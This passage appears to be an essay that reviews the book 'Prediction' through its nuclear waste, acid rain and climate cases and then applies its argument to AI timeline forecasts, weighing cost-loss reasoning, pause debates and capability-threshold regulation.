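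In the 1980s the Department of Energy expected less than a millimetre of water a year to reach the tunnels and thought the water would take tens of thousands of years to travel onward. Some geologists thought that a sloping layer of softer rock above the tunnels would shed water sideways, like a tin roof. The layer later seemed to soak up water and let some of it through where faults had broken it, which explains the title of Metlay's chapter, "From Tin Roof to Torn Wet Blanket". By the late 1990s the department estimated that around five to ten millimetres a year would reach the tunnels.

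The most striking evidence came from chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that nuclear tests in the Pacific spread through the atmosphere in the 1950s. In 1996 scientists from Los Alamos reported traces of it in the exploratory tunnel, which implied that some water had reached the tunnel from the surface in under 50 years. A later team could not reproduce the result, and the disagreement was never fully resolved. Even so, the average flow was at least several times the early estimate.

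Pielke and Conant, citing Metlay, say that officials responded by looking for a solution that would work under many possible futures. They credit engineering with solving the problem, rather than accurate prediction over thousands of years. The history partly supports this account. The Department of Energy's 1984 guidelines ruled out a site if groundwater was likely to escape along a significant route in under 1,000 years. In 2001 the department replaced that test for Yucca Mountain with a test of how the whole system, including its containers, would perform. The design came to rely on a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy and on titanium shields to keep off dripping water.

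But the safety standard still required a forecast. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. In 2004 a federal court rejected the 10,000-year cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the highest doses might come much later. The agency's 2008 rule kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years, so the department had to calculate how an alloy invented in the 1980s would corrode over hundreds of thousands of years.

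Good containers keep doses low across a wide range of water flows, so engineering reduced the need for an accurate forecast of flow. It also created a need for a forecast of corrosion, and only a model could show that the design was robust. Regulators dealt with some of the remaining uncertainty by telling the department to assume that future people would live much as people near the site do today, because nobody could forecast society so far ahead.

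In 2014 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the calculations and concluded that the design would meet the dose limits, but the Obama administration had already abandoned the project. In an analysis for Congress, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, Larson (2026) attributes the delay to political and legal opposition. Waste remains at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. By September 2025 the government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion for failing to take the waste away.

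The Trump administration now wants to store nuclear waste in willing states instead of at Yucca Mountain, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). The administration has signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on campuses that could handle nuclear fuel and waste. Nevada's Democratic senators want to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026). Asking for volunteers may ease the opposition that stalled the project in Nevada, but any permanent store will still need a forecast of how it will perform.

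### Acid rain

Congress passed a law to limit acid rain before the main scientific assessment was complete. In 1980 it had created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, a ten-year research effort that cost more than $500 million. Scientists surveyed lakes and forests and built models to link power-station emissions to acid rain and to its effects on water, trees and buildings. President George H. W. Bush signed the law limiting the emissions in November 1990, about a year before the programme published its final integrated assessment.

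The law required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall ten million tons below their 1980 level and let power companies trade emission permits. Members of Congress had been proposing cuts of about that size since the early 1980s, before the programme had many results. The deadlock ended largely for political reasons. Bush wanted a clean air law, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who supported controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Permit trading was also expected to make the cuts cheaper.

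Congress relied on simpler forecasts and did not need the programme's models to predict which lakes would recover, or when. In 1983 a National Research Council panel had found that cutting emissions across a region would probably reduce acid rain roughly in proportion, and the administration used economic models to estimate what the cuts would cost. The case supports the editors' claim that officials can act without a detailed prediction, but they still needed a rough idea of what the policy would do.

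It is harder to say whether the research delayed the law. The Reagan administration opposed controls for most of the 1980s, arguing that scientists needed to learn more, which is the kind of delay the editors warn about. But coal states and power companies had their own reasons to resist, and might have blocked a law even without the programme.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to less than one million in the early 2020s, although later rules and cheap natural gas caused much of the drop. Congress kept the assessment programme going after 1990 to report on the law's effects. Herrick, who wrote the book's acid rain chapter, and Sarewitz argued in *Ex Post Evaluation* (2000) that scientific assessment is more effective after a policy has begun. Scientists can then measure the policy's effects, and officials can adjust it.

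### Climate

Climate research was a much larger investment. According to Sarewitz and Pielke, Congress had appropriated more than $13 billion through 1998 for the US Global Change Research Program, which had predicting climate change as an overarching aim. The editors thought that neither emissions cuts nor adaptation needed to wait for the results. Pielke and Conant, citing Rayner's chapter, recommend "no-regrets" policies, which are worthwhile whatever the climate does, such as making society less vulnerable to extreme weather and reducing US dependence on foreign energy. They think climate policy can succeed even if forecasts for the next century prove wrong.

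The cost-loss rule shows when this argument holds. If a measure costs $100 million and saves $100 million in fuel, a government can adopt it without a climate forecast. A measure that costs $150 million and saves the same amount of fuel is worthwhile only if it also prevents at least $50 million in expected climate damage. To judge that, the government needs an estimate of the damage and its probability. In 2000, wind and solar power cost far more than coal, so deep cuts in emissions mostly required measures of the second kind.

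Pfaff and Peteet (2001) replied to the editors in *Generating Probabilities in Support of Societal Decision Making*. They accepted that good predictions alone do not produce better decisions, but thought that advice about changing how decisions are made was more useful to policy makers than to scientists. Scientists could help by supplying better probabilities as well as scenarios, including for decisions due soon. Their example was abrupt climate change, where the probability matters a great deal because the harm could be so large. Without probabilities, a government cannot decide from a list of scenarios how much to spend on preventing the worst one. But a poorly founded probability can mislead, as the 95% estimate for an earthquake at Parkfield did.

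Climate models turned out to project global temperature well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming observed afterwards, and ten were consistent with it. A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers assumed the wrong amount of gas, so the study also compared the warming for a given change in the gases and other influences on climate. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The middle scenario published by James Hansen and his colleagues in 1988 projected warming about 50% too fast, mainly because it overestimated future levels of some gases, including chlorofluorocarbons, which governments restricted to protect the ozone layer.

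This is a serious problem for the view that long-range models cannot be trusted because natural systems are open, but less of a problem for the editors' narrower claim. Global average temperature depends mostly on how much heat the whole planet gains and loses, and local differences largely cancel out. But a town planning its drains needs to know about local downpours, and models agree much less about those. The results also took decades to arrive, so officials in 1990 could not have known which projections to trust.

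Accurate projections did not settle the policy dispute either. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and it announced its withdrawal from the 2015 Paris Agreement in 2017 and again in 2025. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. Much of the argument was about who should pay and which countries should cut emissions first, which cannot be determined from a temperature projection. The editors had warned that scientific success might not bring policy success.

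Climate models changed governments' goals. Researchers found that warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so it will continue until net emissions fall to about zero. A government that adopted only no-regrets measures could cut its emissions for decades without learning this. In the Paris Agreement, countries aimed to balance emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century.

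## Does the argument apply to forecasts of AI?

All ten of the book's cases concern forecasts of the natural world. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI, a technology that people are still building, will reach a stated level of ability. The book does not discuss them, so applying its argument to AI extends that argument.

### From prediction to anticipation

Sarewitz and the engineer Braden Allenby, both at Arizona State University, applied the argument to technology policy in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011), a book about technologies that enhance human abilities. They argued that nobody can foresee how such a technology will change society once it is in wide use, and advised governments to make smaller decisions more often so that they can correct their mistakes.

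David Guston, a political scientist and colleague of Sarewitz, developed the related idea of anticipatory governance, by which he means a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while people still can. He tried it at a centre for the study of nanotechnology, which the National Science Foundation began funding in 2005. Its staff worked out several plausible futures instead of choosing the most likely one, discussed them with members of the public, and placed social scientists in laboratories. Guston compares this to lifting weights, which makes a person stronger for tasks that nobody has predicted.

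Like the book's editors, Guston prefers preparation to prediction. But his definition implies a deadline, because people may eventually become unable to manage the technology. A society that plans to build its capacity over ten years needs at least a rough timeline to judge whether it has that long.

### How the forecasts work

The best-known AI timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027, then takes over research, and far exceeds human abilities by the end of the year. Its authors meant it as a fast case. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of them, suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had by then moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were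 later than his.

The project's timeline model originally relied on a measurement by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the AI completes about half the time. The forecasters extend the trend until AI can do all of a company's coding. They then simulate how much faster research goes once AI does more of it, running the simulation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

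In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, by estimating how long the uplift minus one takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the uplift minus one is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, so engineers would work five times as fast.

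In November 2026 the group moved its dates sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that at under 4%.

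All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will become able to replace the best human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods put the replacement of researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because several depend on METR's estimate for a single company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

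Kokotajlo's estimates have moved in both directions. The milestones in the table differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | AI rapidly improving itself | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | Median 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that replaces software engineers | Median late 2029 |
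| April 2026 | AI that replaces software engineers | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces the best researchers | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best researchers | Likely in 2027 |

The estimates for software engineers come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Other forecasters also changed their views, though many sceptics remained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that after METR's findings the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

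These revisions are a good reason to doubt any particular date, but they aren't evidence that progress is slow. Recent forecasts have erred mostly by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

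### The dispute over their use

A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the original *AI 2027* model in 2025 and found serious flaws. *AI 2027* had put about a 40% probability on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at one minute or one day, so today's measurements hardly affect the result. Titotal also found that a curve the forecasters had published did not match the one in their simulation. He objected to people making serious life decisions based on such a model, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

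An infinite time horizon is less absurd than it sounds, since a person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a longer one. But titotal was right that the date depended largely on the shape of the curve, and the forecasters later gave this as one reason for seeking other methods. His criticism was not a reason to expect slower progress, and the revised model underestimated the pace of progress.

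Defenders of the forecast replied that a flawed model can still guide action, and that doing nothing could also turn out to be a mistake. Someone who saves more or moves into AI safety work loses little if AI arrives late. They also questioned whether any plan is robust, in the sense of working well whether AI arrives early or late. A person who expects powerful AI within three years might go straight into state politics, while one who expects it in 30 might spend a decade gaining expertise. Doing half of each could be a poor plan in both cases. Building a better model also takes time, and there may not be enough if AI is close.

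Some campaigners for a pause in AI development want less attention to timelines for a different reason. They think the danger has been clear for years, so a pause is right whether the most powerful systems are two years away or ten. They argue that a plan is too fragile if every new forecast changes it. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 for worse ones that would finish sooner. Their critics answer that careful forecasts have persuaded officials who would otherwise have ignored AI. The case for a pause also depends on a forecast, because a pause is worth its drawbacks only if continued development is dangerous enough.

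The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the problem of planning in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which he wrote before the November update. He argues that experts disagree so much that everyone should spread their probability over many years. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time had a median of 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. If someone summarises this as "four years", listeners take it to mean three to five, much as people at Grand Forks took the forecast of 49 feet as a maximum. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years.

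Ord wants governments to prepare more for AI arriving early than the probabilities alone would suggest, because that is when they would be least ready. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also defends slow work, such as writing a book or starting a research field, because it can achieve a great deal if AI takes longer. A country can fund both quick and slow projects, even though one person may have to choose between them, which partly answers the objection that robust plans do not exist.

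The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want policies that work under several futures, but they expect a slower transformation. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI's effects depend on how fast organisations adopt it, which takes decades even when the technology improves quickly. They recommend building resilience through measures such as stronger cyber defences, more technical expertise in government and better incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because a failure at one could then do more damage. METR's finding is compatible with slow adoption in the rest of the economy, but the acceleration is occurring at AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately.

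People with very different timelines therefore support resilience. The harder disagreement is over measures such as a pause or a licence to train, which one side considers essential and the other harmful.

### When a sharper forecast would matter

The cost-loss rule can separate these cases. It justifies a measure when the probability of harm exceeds the measure's cost-loss ratio, which is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose first that 35–65% is the probability of the harm itself. A measure is then worthwhile across the whole range if its ratio is below 0.35, and nowhere in the range if its ratio is above 0.65. A more precise forecast could change the decision only for measures with ratios in between.

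Suppose a measure would prevent a loss of $100 billion. If it costs $20 billion, a government should adopt it whether the probability of the loss is 35% or 65%, so narrowing that range wouldn't change the decision. If it costs $50 billion, the government should adopt it at 65% but not at 35%. If the two probabilities are equally likely to be right, the government can expect to lose $50 billion whether it acts or not. Knowing which is right would reduce the expected loss to $42.5 billion, so the government should pay up to $7.5 billion to find out.

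But the 35–65% range is only the chance that such AI arrives before 2028, and it might arrive without causing the harm. If it has a 10% chance of causing the harm once it arrives, the overall probability of harm is 3.5–6.5%, and a measure is worthwhile at both ends of the range only if it costs less than 3.5% of the loss. People disagree far more about this second probability than about the date. If reasonable estimates of it run from 1% to 50%, the highest is 50 times the lowest, while the top of the timeline range is less than twice the bottom. Research on whether developers can control such systems would then improve more decisions than research on the date. This supports the argument in *Prediction* that the most sought-after forecast may not be the most useful one, although the decision still depends on an estimate of risk.

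The calculation also treats 2028 as a cut-off. Better protection against the theft of AI models would still be useful if the most powerful ones arrived in 2030, so the relevant probability is higher for a lasting measure. The range reflects the views of one group, so its ends are not firm limits. Ord's distribution implied about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. Someone who still holds that view would reject many measures that would be worth taking at 35%, but would accept the cheapest.

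### Rules tied to ability instead of dates

Governments can depend less on timelines by writing rules that apply when AI reaches a set level of ability. If dangerous AI arrived in 2027, a law that required outside testing from January 2028 would come too late, whereas a law that required testing for any model above the set level would apply whenever such a model appeared.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules of this kind in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments and limits on AI improving itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that one possible limit is a waiting period before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" may help to build its successors. Under the proposal, the government could also block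 a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, because they reward companies for making models safer.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day and proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Parekh notes that OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

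A rule triggered by an AI's abilities still requires a forecast of how much time there will be to respond. Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build, and regulators require companies to start building it when AI reaches an ability that, at the past rate of progress, would come twelve months before the dangerous one. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the gap shrinks to about nine months and the safeguard is ready in time. If progress is twice as fast, the gap is six months and the safeguard is two months late. Crews at Grand Forks had the same problem when they tried to raise the levees with the river already rising. Regulators also need tests that detect the ability reliably, and they have to decide what counts as "significantly greater". Agencies that need trained staff before the first threshold have to start preparing by a fixed date.

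People also disagree about how long the wait should be. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If it took six more generations of Claude once AI began improving itself, as he supposes, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who should stop the car instead of slowing down. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

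### How AI differs from the book's cases

The Red River would have risen to the same height whatever the Weather Service had forecast, but AI developers read forecasts of AI and can change the outcome. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", since the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. If enough companies slow down and AI misses the 2027 dates, critics may call the forecast wrong even though people had heeded it. A forecast that AI will arrive early could also persuade rivals to hurry.

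Climate modellers face a milder version of this problem, because emissions depend on policy. They publish separate projections for different emissions paths, and later researchers can check the one closest to what happened. AI forecasters could do the same for different degrees of slowdown. Developers may also respond more to the progress they observe than to long-range forecasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace partly because of how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

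AI timelines also get little feedback. In its 2026 comparisons of people and bots, the forecasting platform Metaculus used questions with answers due within months, so it could score both. Nobody can score a forecast of when AI will outperform all experts until it does or the predicted date passes. Forecasters can check the steps along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. A good score on these early steps would be weak evidence about the last one, in which AI takes over its own development, because nobody has observed that step.

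As in the mining cases, some of the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the result. AI companies attract investors by promising rapid progress, and several forecasts use their employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may be too high. METR provides an outside check, which the mining cases often lacked. Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders have exaggerated only slightly.

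The most important difference may be that some mistakes with AI would be irreversible. Sarewitz and his colleagues favour acting on what people know, monitoring the results and correcting the policy, which works when society can recover from its mistakes. Grand Forks could rebuild behind stronger levees after the 1997 flood. A government cannot take back a stolen AI model once others have copied it, and it may not get a second chance if people lose control of a powerful system. So waiting for a better forecast is riskier with AI than in most of the book's cases. But a two-month delay in training postpones benefits that people can mostly still have later. A long pause is harder to judge, because a country that stopped alone might permanently lose its lead to a less careful one.
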